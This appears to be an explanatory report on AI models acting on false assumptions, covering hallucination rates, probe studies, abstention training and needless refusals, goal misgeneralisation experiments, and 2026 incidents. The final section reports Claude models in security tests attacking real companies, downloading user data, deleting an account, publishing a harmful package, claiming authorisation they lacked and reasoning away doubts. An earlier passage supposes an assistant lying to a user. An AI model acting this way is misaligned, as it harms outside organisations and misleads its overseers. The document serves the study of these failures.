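The small average change is harder to interpret. A model that doesn't know the answer can't tell that it is missing from the list, so some of the failures reflect ignorance of the Arctic. No expert checked the questions, and some of the answers marked correct may be wrong.

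### What guessing rates measure

The company Artificial Analysis regularly tests how often models guess, using *AA-Omniscience*, a set of 6,000 factual questions in six broad subject areas. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of all those it did not answer correctly. The model declined to answer most of the rest.

The rates vary widely. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, reported 81% for GPT-5, 64% for Grok 4 and 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 92% for its predecessor.

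These figures are weak evidence of whether a model can tell that structure is missing, because every question in the test has an answer. The model may lack the knowledge to answer, but it is right to assume that the question is sound. A model could be very good at declining questions about obscure facts and still calculate a dose for a dog of unknown weight.

A low rate also doesn't prove that a model can tell what it knows, because a model can get one by declining nearly every question. The lowest rate that Artificial Analysis lists, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. A high rate doesn't necessarily mean many wrong answers. A model that knows 90 answers out of 100 and guesses wrongly on the other 10 has a rate of 100% but makes only 10 errors. A model that knows 20 and guesses wrongly on a quarter of the other 80 has a rate of 25% but makes 20 errors.

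A hallucination rate is meaningful only alongside the test and formula that produced it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra gave a rate of 4.2%, then 2% later the same day. Both figures are far below the 51% that Artificial Analysis measured.

### Representing a flaw, acting on it and reporting it

A model can warn a user that a question is flawed only if it represents the flaw internally, that representation affects its answer, and the answer mentions the flaw. Research has found failures at each of these steps.

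Researchers check whether a model represents the flaw in a problem by training a *probe*, a simple classifier, on the model's internal activity. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five open reasoning models unsolvable mathematics problems and allowed them to reply "I don't know". The models abstained on 17% to 54% of the problems. By the end of the reasoning, probes could classify problems as solvable or unsolvable with more than 80% accuracy for most of the models.

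However, a probe may be detecting only wording. Researchers often score probes by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random unanswerable question above a random answerable one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports that a classifier given only the words of the questions scored 0.87 on SelfAware, a popular dataset. SelfAware's unanswerable questions are often philosophical, and its answerable ones come from other sources.

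*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) avoided much of this problem by including pairs of mathematics problems with almost identical wording. Across six open models, probes trained on one mathematics dataset scored 0.77 to 0.97 on another. Probes trained on SelfAware scored 0.46 to 0.57 on one of the mathematics datasets, little better than guessing. The models therefore seem to represent missing information in mathematics, but there is no good evidence that they have a general internal signal that something is wrong with a question.

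A model may represent a flaw internally without this affecting what it writes. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes an unusually clear case, in which models judged whether a conclusion followed from its premises. One model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no" was usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones (AUROC 0.887). But "yes" outscored "no" for nearly all conclusions of both kinds, so the model almost always answered "yes". Replacing the cut-off of zero with a fitted value made 81% of its answers correct.

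*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) contains 1,404 pairs of simulated physics videos with questions. In one version of each pair the outcome is clear, and in the other it is impossible to determine, for example because a wall hides a collision. Sixteen models abstained on between 3% and 49% of the impossible cases. Probes trained on model activations from one type of scene could detect missing evidence in another with an AUROC of up to 0.91. Strengthening the corresponding internal signal made models abstain more, and weakening it made them abstain less, so the signal can influence answers, though it often doesn't.

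The same gap appears in written reasoning, where no probe is needed to see it. When given the word problems with a deleted number, DeepSeek-R1 suggested that the problem might be unsolvable in 95.5% of its responses, on average by the second step, but abstained in only 16.5%. Some of these doubts may have been routine, since reasoning models often second-guess themselves. Still, words such as "perhaps" and "maybe" appeared about ten times as often as in responses to the sound versions, while the responses were less than three times as long.

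A model can respond to missing information by supplying its own. Tsvilodub and colleagues describe a model that lacked the number of students on a campus, so it chose a typical number and calculated with it. In the study by Liu and colleagues, one model invented a handling charge of $9.99. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) proposes treating such errors as answers to a different question from the one the user asked. The answer may be correct for that other question, but a user who doesn't know about the substitution can't tell that their own question wasn't the one answered.

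*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) shows why it matters when a model fails to report a problem. A probe separated hazardous from harmless clinical cases in Qwen 2.5 7B with an AUROC of 98.2%, but the model's responses flagged only 45.1% of the hazards. The study calls this a gap of 53 percentage points. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because AUROC measures ranking and the other is a detection rate, but the model still failed to report more than half of the hazards.

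Most tests of abstention can't separate acting on a flaw from reporting it, because a model passes only if it does both. Yang and Wang's impossible mechanics problems come closer to separating the two, because Claude models sometimes explained the flaw and still marked the problem "solved".

### Remedies and needless refusals

The simplest remedy is a warning in the prompt. When Pramono and colleagues told models to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, all 16 abstained more on the impossible videos. GPT-5's abstention rate at high reasoning effort rose from 10% to 57%. On the clear videos, 13 models abstained needlessly less than 6% of the time, but Gemma 4 E4B did so 26% of the time. Like Luchins's "Don't be blind", such a warning also gives models a hint that there is something to find, and someone has to suspect a problem in advance to include it.

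Developers can also train models on unanswerable questions. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared a warning in the prompt with two kinds of training. One was reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for abstaining on flawed questions and answering sound ones. The other, "judge first", also taught the model to decide whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it was not.

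| Model and method | Noticed the gap | Abstained | Refused sound questions | Correct on sound questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 14B, unchanged | 45.3% | 18.6% | 0% | 91.8% |
| Prompt warning | 56.5% | 52.7% | 0.4% | 89.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 52.7% | 0.6% | 90.3% |
| Judge first | 88.7% | 88.5% | 7.6% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3 30B, unchanged | 52.9% | 21.1% | 0% | 97.5% |
| Prompt warning | 72.8% | 65.8% | 1.2% | 94.0% |
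| Reinforcement learning | 69.4% | 63.6% | 1.0% | 96.1% |
| Judge first | 72.9% | 72.4% | 5.3% | 93.4% |

With the judge-first method, both models abstained almost every time they detected a gap. The method helped DeepSeek detect many more gaps than the prompt warning did, but it made no difference to how many Qwen detected, so Qwen still answered more than a quarter of the flawed questions.

Whether the extra refusals are worthwhile depends on how common flawed questions are. Compared with the prompt warning, the judge-first method raises DeepSeek's score by 35.8 points on flawed questions and lowers it by 2.3 on sound ones. If an unsupported answer is as bad as losing a correct one, the method is better only when more than about 6% of questions are flawed. For Qwen, the threshold is about 8%. The thresholds would be lower in medicine, where an unsupported answer can do much more harm than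 a refusal.

The judge-first training also raised the average entropy of the forecasts on flawed questions from 0.36 to 0.63, mostly around words about the missing information. Entropy is a predictor's expected loss under its own forecast, so the unchanged model's forecasts were confident even though the text rested on an invented premise. The comparison is imperfect because the retrained model wrote much shorter responses with different content.

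Tsvilodub and colleagues rewarded models for stopping soon after they identified missing information. Abstention improved by 14.7% according to the abstract and 17.5 percentage points according to the results section, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points. They trained and tested on different questions from the same two collections, so the models could have learned what flawed questions in those collections look like. Gu and colleagues trained mainly on mathematics and also tested on history and medicine, which is better evidence that the training carries over to new subjects, although a question can be flawed in ways that no training set covers.

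A third approach adds a separate check. Liu and colleagues monitored a model's internal activity and prompted it to abstain when a probe indicated an unsolvable problem. In an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, this raised abstention from 17% to 61% and lowered accuracy on solvable problems by only one point. In MedEinst, making a model list the evidence for and against each diagnosis modestly reduced its errors on altered cases.

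A check for missing structure can fail when the structure is missing in an unfamiliar way. Kamiński and colleagues tested a probe meant to block answers to flawed questions, using datasets that were not in its training data. The probe worked better than no intervention but worse than a one-line instruction to abstain when unsure. In the two models they examined in detail, it blocked answers to 94% to 99% of the mathematics problems, although half of these were sound, and to none of the questions about a text passage. Within each dataset, the probe still usually ranked flawed questions above sound ones, but the cut-off for blocking was wrong for the new datasets.

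Detecting missing information isn't enough if the model then handles it badly. Kamiński and colleagues also tested conversations in which a simulated user revealed a task bit by bit and could answer questions. A perfect detector, with access to the true labels, made models ask for clarification whenever information was missing. Qwen3.5 9B completed 72% of the tasks with this detector and 76% without it. It completed 84% when there was no detector but everything the user had said was restated before the final answer.

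## When a false assumption becomes a wrong goal

A wrong answer to a single question does limited harm because the model stops there. An agent that takes many steps can keep working towards an outcome nobody intended, and a more skilful agent will get closer to it.

The standard example uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent usually ignored it and went to the end of the level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still explains goal misgeneralisation with an experiment of this kind.

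### Three definitions

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation for reinforcement learning. It occurs when an agent earns little of its training reward in a new setting because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward. To make "appears" precise, they compare two explanations of the path τ that the agent takes. One is that the agent is heading for some goal R. The other is that it is a "device" that follows some fixed rule d and has no goal. The probability of the path under each explanation is an average over the possible goals or rules:

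p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) p(R) and p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) p(d).

The behaviour counts as goal-directed if p_agent is larger. The researchers calculated both for a small grid. The probability of being goal-directed was above 99.9% for an agent that walked to the goal's old position, but only 7% for one that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

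The definition by Shah and colleagues covers any learning system, including a language model with a few examples in its prompt. It requires that, in the new setting, a little tuning would get the model to achieve the intended goal, but without tuning the model does not achieve that goal and achieves some other one. The tuning condition excludes an agent that could not have done what its developers wanted.

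Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a formal version in which a goal is a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes. If U is the intended function and V is another one, then:

- An agent is *robustly capable* for U in a set of situations if it earns the highest possible expected U in all of them.
- Training is *ambiguous* between U and V if exactly the same behaviour is best for both throughout training.
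- An agent *goal-misgeneralises* if it is robustly capable for U in training, but in new situations it is robustly capable for V and does very badly by U.

Suppose a developer trains a model to judge whether code is correct, using labels from an engineer who makes no mistakes on the training examples. The model then earns the same reward whether its goal is to give the correct label or the label the engineer would give. The two goals lead to different labels on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

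Friedl and colleagues prove that ambiguous training may produce an agent that goal-misgeneralises. They assume that the two goals diverge enough and that training may produce any agent that is robustly capable in training. The result follows almost directly from the definitions, since an agent that pursues the unintended goal does perfectly in training. The proof doesn't show how likely this outcome is. Real networks also fall short of the best possible behaviour, so they can meet the formal definition only approximately.

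### The argument and the objections to it

The route from an assumed structure to a wrong goal has four premises:

1. A regularity held throughout training.
2. While it held, the intended goal and another goal earned the same reward.
3. The learner's inductive bias favoured the other goal.
4. The learner's competence survives when the regularity breaks.

If all four are true, the system will competently pursue the other goal once the regularity is gone.

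A model can learn a wrong goal when a regularity holds throughout training. Developers can try to prevent this by varying the training. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin much more reliably. But developers have to think of a regularity before they can vary it, and Shah and colleagues point out that training always leaves many things fixed, such as the absence of a major world war.

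An agent's own actions can also end a regularity. In one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. While the agent was bad at chopping, getting better at it always increased its reward. Once it was good enough, it cut down every tree in most of its environments and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to limit its chopping.

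A model can learn the wrong goal even when that goal earns slightly less reward in training than the intended one. This matters because exact ties must be rare in a varied environment. A small difference in reward could steer training towards the intended goal, but *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows that it doesn't always do so. Suppose the return on each level is between 0 and 1, and a share α of training levels tells the two goals apart. An agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most α of return on average, because it can lose return only on those levels. If training stops when the agent is within ε of the best possible return, and α is no larger than ε, the agent can still be pursuing the wrong goal when training stops.

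One experiment used a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training, the mouse went for the corner instead of the cheese unless the cheese was somewhere else in at least about 10% of the training levels. In a maze where the cheese was usually on a dish, placing it away from the dish in about 1% of levels was enough for the mouse to go for the cheese.

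Training can amplify small differences in reward by favouring levels with high *regret*, the gap between an agent's score and the best possible score. A mouse that always heads for the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so training will include more of them. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods worked when only 1% of levels distinguished the goals. However, these methods need a way to find such levels and a correct reward on them. In a more complex game, one method did worse than ordinary training because it estimated regret badly.

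**The learner's bias favoured the other goal.** This is the weakest premise, because nothing guarantees it. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had followed colour. Brown and Young's maze agents were drawn more to shape, so the winning feature varies between set-ups. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so those examples are a poor guide to how often it happens.

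Langosco and colleagues defend the premise by arguing that unintended goals are often easier to learn, either because they involve simpler features or because they give the learner something to aim for more often. In one of their games, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When tested on levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. It sometimes tried to collect the pictures of keys it already held. This is a reason to expect the premise to be true fairly often, but researchers still have to establish it case by case.

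**Competence survives.** The change that removes the regularity could also break the agent's skills. The navigation agent, for example, got stuck when Shah and colleagues turned its view upside down. But it kept its skills when they changed its partner instead. Its task was to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, and in training it often had a partner that took the correct route. When the new partner took a wrong route, the agent followed it skilfully past the obstacles and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. Whether competence survives therefore depends on what changes, and moving a coin doesn't affect how to jump over a monster.

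### Wanting the coin or wanting the right-hand end

An agent that runs past the coin may want the coin and wrongly believe that it is at the right-hand end, or it may want to reach the right-hand end. "Want" and "believe" are shorthand for whatever plays these roles in the system. Either kind of agent runs right and gets the coin in training, so we can't tell from training behaviour which kind it is.

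Information can correct an agent's false belief, but it doesn't change the agent's goal. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurants for a user called Alice. During the pandemic it offers her a table, and she asks for a video call instead. If the assistant only had an outdated belief about Alice's preferences, it would now arrange the call. But its goal is to schedule restaurant meetings, so it tries to change her mind by telling her, falsely, that vaccinated people can't catch the virus.

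Three tests could separate the two explanations for the CoinRun agent:

| Test | If it wants the coin | If it wants the right-hand end |
|---|---|---|
| Show it a coin on the way | Goes to the coin | Keeps going right |
| Correct its belief about where coins are | Searches elsewhere | Keeps going right |
| Offer both, equally close and in plain view | Takes the coin | Goes to the right-hand end |

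Each test can mislead. An agent might want the coin but fail to recognise it in an unfamiliar place, a possibility Langosco and colleagues mention. A correction must not reward the agent for finding coins elsewhere, because that could give it a new goal. Offering both is fair only if the agent can perceive and reach both.

The tests also rest on an assumption that behaviour can't confirm. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward function R and a planner p that turns the reward into behaviour π, written p(R) = π. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. An agent that runs right might have a good planner and a reward for running right, or a planner that always makes the worst choice and a reward for staying away from the right-hand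 end.

Observing the agent in more environments doesn't solve this problem. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't either, since absurd pairs like this one can be as simple as sensible ones. The three tests therefore have to assume that the agent acts reasonably, given what it wants and believes.

People often explain each other's behaviour in terms of preferences and beliefs. In an experiment in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), participants explained someone's choice of where to eat by citing preferences, such as liking one doughnut shop better than another, and false beliefs, such as thinking that a noodle shop was open. If we know what a familiar creature wants, we can often work out what it believes, and vice versa. For example, we know that a dog wants unattended food, so we can tell from its behaviour where it thinks the food is. *Difficulties with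 Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we are often unsure about both the beliefs and the preferences of AI systems.

Even if a model of the world guides an agent's behaviour, past behaviour is a limited guide to what the agent will do in new situations. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives mathematical bounds on such predictions.

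### What the CoinRun agents did

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels of the game *CoinRun* with the coin at the right-hand end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin placed at random. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a simple program that moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.50%. The agent could therefore have collected most of its coins by accident, and its skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the other 3.63 percentage points.

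In one test level, this agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view just behind it. We would expect this behavior if its goal were to reach the right-hand end, but this is a single example.

Langosco and colleagues more systematically tested the effect of showing the coin. Their training method uses a *critic*, a part of the network that estimates how much reward is still to come. Across 950 images, the estimate was highest at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. If the critic had learned to associate reward with the coin, a visible coin should have raised the estimate.

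They also made the wall at the end of the level passable. The agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. The part of the network that chooses actions had apparently learned to go right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to being at the wall. The critic's lack of response to the coin is therefore only indirect evidence about what drove the agent's actions. The coin seems to have had some influence, since the agent missed it less often than it would have missed an invisible one.

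Correcting this agent's belief is hardly possible. Its network keeps no memory of earlier images, and its weights no longer change after training, so it can't retain the fact that coins have moved. Overall, the evidence favours a wrong goal over a false belief about the coin's position. The network may instead never have learned to distinguish the coin from the end of the level, in which case the agent had no belief about the coin to correct.

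The agent that followed the misleading partner comes closer to testing whether evidence against a false assumption changes a model's behavior. It received its past rewards as an input, so it had evidence that each wrong sphere lost it points, but it kept following. If its goal had been to follow the correct order and it had assumed that the partner knew that order, the penalties should have made it stop. But its partners in training had always been reliable, so it may never have learned to use penalties in this way. Its training also included an extra task of predicting the partner's position, which may have encouraged it to follow.

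Armstrong and colleagues also provide evidence that a CoinRun agent can learn to pursue the coin with little extra training, as Shah and colleagues' definition requires. Their method compared images from training with images from 50 new levels, for which it had no rewards. It produced two candidate goals, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end, from which a person could choose the coin. Training the agent on that goal for another 100,000 steps, compared with 200 million in the original training, raised its success rate to 71.70%. The retrained agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins, so the researchers' claim to have solved the problem goes too far.

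### Gopher's needless question

When Gopher asked "What's 6?", it relied on a structure that all ten of its examples shared, but it is less clear that it had a wrong goal. It handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, so it had not simply learned to copy the two questions in each example. Shah and colleagues describe its unintended goal as asking the user at least one question before answering.

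This is goal misgeneralisation by their definition, because the model could do the sum and its behaviour fitted the other goal. But a false belief explains the model's question equally well. Every example had contained something unknown, so the model may have treated the 6 as unknown too. The prompt's instruction to answer once all the values were known doesn't rule this out, because a model that treated the 6 as unknown would still be following the instruction when it asked.

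A clearer test would tell the model that the expression contains no unknowns. If the model still asked a question, the better explanation would be that it had a goal of asking. Without such a test, the experiment is good evidence that the model made a false assumption and gave a wrong reply, but weak evidence that it had a wrong goal.

### Goals that outlast their training

In Brown and Young's maze experiments, an agent in training received 1 point for reaching the goal object and lost 0.1 points for each step that did not reach it. The goals were 12 objects, combining three colours with four shapes. The researchers trained 12 agents on one goal each, then trained eight copies of each agent, each on a different second goal, which gave 108 agents. Each stage of training lasted 3 million steps.

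They then tested the agents on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object each agent reached first. Some of these objects had a colour or shape that no goal had ever had. To check whether an agent's choices were consistent, Brown and Young gave each object a single score, s, and assumed that

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. For 89.7% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even though their training had never required them to choose between two rewarded objects.

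Those preferences also reflected the agents' earlier training. If the second goal shared no feature with the first, agents were still attracted to the first goal's colour and shape after the second stage. If the two goals shared a feature, the extra attraction of that feature made the second goal's new feature less attractive than it would otherwise have been.

Brown and Young explain these effects with a method they call *latent policy gradients*. It describes an agent using ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, instead of the 4.8 million weights in its network. In the simplest version, an object's value is the number for its colour plus the number for its shape. The method simulates training by adjusting these numbers to make the agent more likely to reach its goal. The adjustments behave roughly as if they stop once the goal's value reaches a fixed target.

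Suppose the target is 4, every number starts at 0, and all features are equally easy to learn. These invented figures give the following results:

| Training | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |

At the start of the second stage, the black cross already has a value of 2 because of its shape. It needs only 2 more, so black and cross each gain 1. Black ends up with half the value it would have had without the first stage. Red keeps its value of 2, because nothing in the second stage lowers it. The red cross is now worth 5 and the black cross 4. This imaginary agent would therefore choose the red cross about 73% of the time, even though its most recent training rewarded only the black one.

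The full method lets some features gain value faster than others and lets training on one feature change the value of another. It has 57 settings, which Brown and Young fitted to 298 agents, including some whose training mazes also contained an unrewarded object. When they fitted the settings only to agents with one stage of training, the method still predicted the preferences of agents with two stages. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, and they used one type of network and one kind of task.

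These results support the premise that a learner's bias determines which goal it acquires, and show that earlier training can become part of that bias. A developer who retrains an agent on a new goal therefore can't assume that the old goal is gone.

The experiments are weaker evidence about wrong goals, because most of the test pairs had no intended choice. They also don't rule out a different false belief, since an agent might want reward and believe that red things bring it. If the second stage contained nothing red, the agent had no chance to learn that red things no longer brought reward.

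### Training that selects a ready-made behaviour

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, show that training on one set of questions can make a language model fail on identical questions with a different label. They first built two behaviours into a small model, Gemma 3 1B, by fine-tuning it on 1,500 sample replies to multiple-choice questions. Each question had the label A or B. In half the replies, the model called itself Alice, answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B. In the other half, it called itself Bob and did the reverse. After fine-tuning, the model used each name about half the time.

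The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A only, and rewarded correct answers whatever name the model used. The model soon called itself Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on questions labelled A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, and its accuracy on questions labelled B fell from 0.40 to zero. Training on B had the opposite effect. The questions were the same under both labels, so the model still had the knowledge it needed to answer them. It also gained little new knowledge, since the original Gemma had scored 0.65 before any of this training.

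A simple mathematical model explains the selection. Suppose the model uses behaviour i with probability w_i, that this behaviour earns an average reward r_i, and that the average over all behaviours is r̄. Training then pushes behaviour i up or down in proportion to

w_i × (r_i − r̄).

Behaviours with below-average rewards decline. If two behaviours tie for the highest reward, the one that is already more common gets the stronger push, so one that starts at 50% gets five times the push of one that starts at 10%. This supports the argument for goal misgeneralisation in one respect, because an unintended goal can win without earning more reward than the intended one if it starts out more common. But the calculation assumes that training changes only how often the model uses each behaviour, not the behaviours themselves.

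Barzdukas and colleagues also tested whether repeated training on recent data would prevent such failures. They built in three behaviours, in which the model answered questions labelled with years up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. Training on questions labelled 2025 and then 2026 improved accuracy for each of those years, but accuracy for 2027 stayed at zero. This was expected, since none of the built-in behaviours involved answering questions labelled 2027.

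The researchers had taught the model to refuse, so the experiment shows that such a failure is possible but not that it would arise on its own. The model also wasn't assuming a structure that is not there, because it refused when the label changed from A to B. A model that falsely assumed every question was labelled A would have kept answering. The experiment supports the more general point that success in training doesn't determine what a model will do elsewhere.

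### Telling a goal from a habit

Shah and colleagues' definition is broad enough to count many consistent errors as goals. When a vision model answers that a five-legged puma has four legs, a simple explanation is that it assumed the usual number was correct. Under the definition, its goal could also be described as giving the usual number, but that adds nothing to the simpler explanation.

Describing a system as having a goal is more useful when it changes its actions to reach the same outcome from different starting points. "Go right" is a borderline case, since a simple program can do it. The agent that collected every key is a clearer case, because the keys were in different places in each maze and it had to find a new route every time. The mouse that always went to the corner also had to find its way through mazes it hadn't seen before. These agents relied on a regularity from training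 and then competently pursued the wrong thing, so they are evidence for each step from an assumed structure to a wrong goal. But the evidence comes from small games that researchers designed or altered so that two goals would require different actions.

The evidence from language models is much weaker. Gopher's question, the old answers to altered puzzles and the refusals by "Alice" are all wrong outputs, but none of them required the model to overcome an obstacle to reach a goal. A stronger test would block a model's usual way of reaching the supposed goal and check whether it finds another. This test requires a model that acts over many steps, like the agents in the 2026 incidents on real computer systems.

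## Models that treated real computer systems as part of an exercise

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that some of its Claude models had attacked real organisations during security tests. It had started looking after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had broken out of an isolated test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that in six of them a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), published in September, added a seventh run, from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

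All seven runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a computer on a practice network and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where the models could look. But a configuration mistake had left the internet connection open.

In a sealed exercise, every system a model can reach is part of the exercise. With the open connection, this was no longer true, but all the models kept acting as if it were.

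### How the cases differ

| Model | What it took the real systems for | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines belonging to the exercise | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company taking part in the exercise | It lost access |
| Internal research model | Simulated systems, then a real company | It stopped by itself |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulated internet | The session timed out |

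Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that had almost the same name as a real one. After failing to find the flag on the practice target, it came across the real company's website, wrote that the company was real, and attacked it. It downloaded user data and deleted an account. Anthropic later replayed the run up to various points and asked the model questions. The model said 89% of the time that the company was real, but it also said 75% of the time that it had authorisation. When the researchers asked who had given the authorisation, it always conceded that its actions were not permitted. It had wrongly assumed that it had permission, and had hardly examined that assumption during the attack.

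The early version of Opus 4.6 also assumed that whatever it could reach was part of the exercise. It had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the task, but a fault prevented it. It never described the outside machines as simulated.

The internal research model, which is about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the practice machine shut down on schedule. It found the open internet and spent about 50,000 tokens trying to work out whether the internet was real. It decided it was inside a sealed copy of the whole internet and took the neighbouring machines for other contestants' targets. Much later it recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped.

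In July, Anthropic cautiously treated this as a sign that more advanced models respond better. Later replays made it look more like luck. When the researchers restarted the model from the moment of recognition, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, about two thirds of runs would stop within 200 actions. But if it kept repeating the same reasoning, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is more likely.

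Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then entered a real security company's database. Early on, it had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It later dismissed this concern, partly because the systems' date was in 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged. When automated security scanners installed the package, the model took them for scripted characters.

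### Editing the evidence and replaying the run

A model's written reasoning may not drive its actions. To test this, the researchers cut a transcript off at a chosen point, changed the evidence in it, and let the model continue many times. If a model attacks because it thinks the target is simulated, making the target look more real should reduce the attacks. If the attacks continue at the same rate, either the edit did not change the model's belief or the belief was not causing the attacks.

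| Model | Change to the transcript | What the researchers counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs of a real system | Acted outside the test environment | about 45% | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Reminder to use only the named systems | Stopped | 0% | 90% |
| Research model | Invented name in place of the real company's | Stopped | 5.5% | 0% |
| Research model | Added thought that the system is real | Stopped | 5.5% | 100% |
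| Opus 4.7 | Record of a long-established business | Acted on the company's system | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice that access is not permitted | Acted on the company's system | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | Instruction forbidding access | Acted on the company's system | 69% | 0% |

The most troubling result is in the first row, where the replays started just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. When there were signs that the system was real, Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead with publishing just as often.

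At the end of the replays, the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real people or systems. It acknowledged this possibility in 17% of replays with signs of a real system and 10% of replays without them, and the error bars overlap. The edit may have led the model to mention reality more often without much changing how likely it thought real harm was. If so, the fact that it carried on is not clear evidence of indifference, because a model that sincerely but wrongly believed it was in an exercise would have done the same.

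When a stronger edit added one line explicitly stating that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route. In 22% of replays, it instead looked for a simulated way to publish it.

Mythos 5 was also much less likely to follow a reminder about scope once it had taken a few more actions. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. The other two models the researchers studied in depth showed the same pattern. The transcripts already contained a long series of the model's own harmful actions, so these rates show how hard it is to interrupt an attack and are a poor guide to how often a model would start one.

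### Why Anthropic judged Mythos 5 misaligned

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed the prompt. In September, it withdrew that view, saying it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It then identified two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness, and considered Mythos 5's case the worst.

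Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that the systems were real. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the run without the context, the copies judged 79% of it to be from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only about 1% as real.

The comparison exaggerates the bias, because the copies saw the output without the context telling the model that it was in a simulation. Someone with good reason to expect a realistic imitation should interpret a realistic detail differently from someone without such a reason. A perfect copy of the internet would produce the same observations as the real one, so no observation could help tell them apart. The research model's theory of a sealed copy was very hard to disprove because it described something close to a perfect copy.

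Mythos 5 became less likely to acknowledge possible real-world effects as the run went on, which is harder to excuse. Shortly after it chose its plan, it acknowledged them in about 88% of its answers to follow-up questions. This fell to about 15% by action 250 and to near zero by the time the model published the package, around action 1,400. The prompt had not changed and the evidence that the systems were real had grown, so neither explains the fall. The model's own reasoning had also accumulated, and it described the results of 72% of the run's actions as part of the simulation. Bilalić and colleagues found a similar loop in chess players, whose first idea guided what they noticed next.

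Mythos 5 also contradicted itself. When it admitted some chance of harm, often around 10%, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it changed its answer and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. At one point it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to between 1% and 2% when challenged, without any new evidence.

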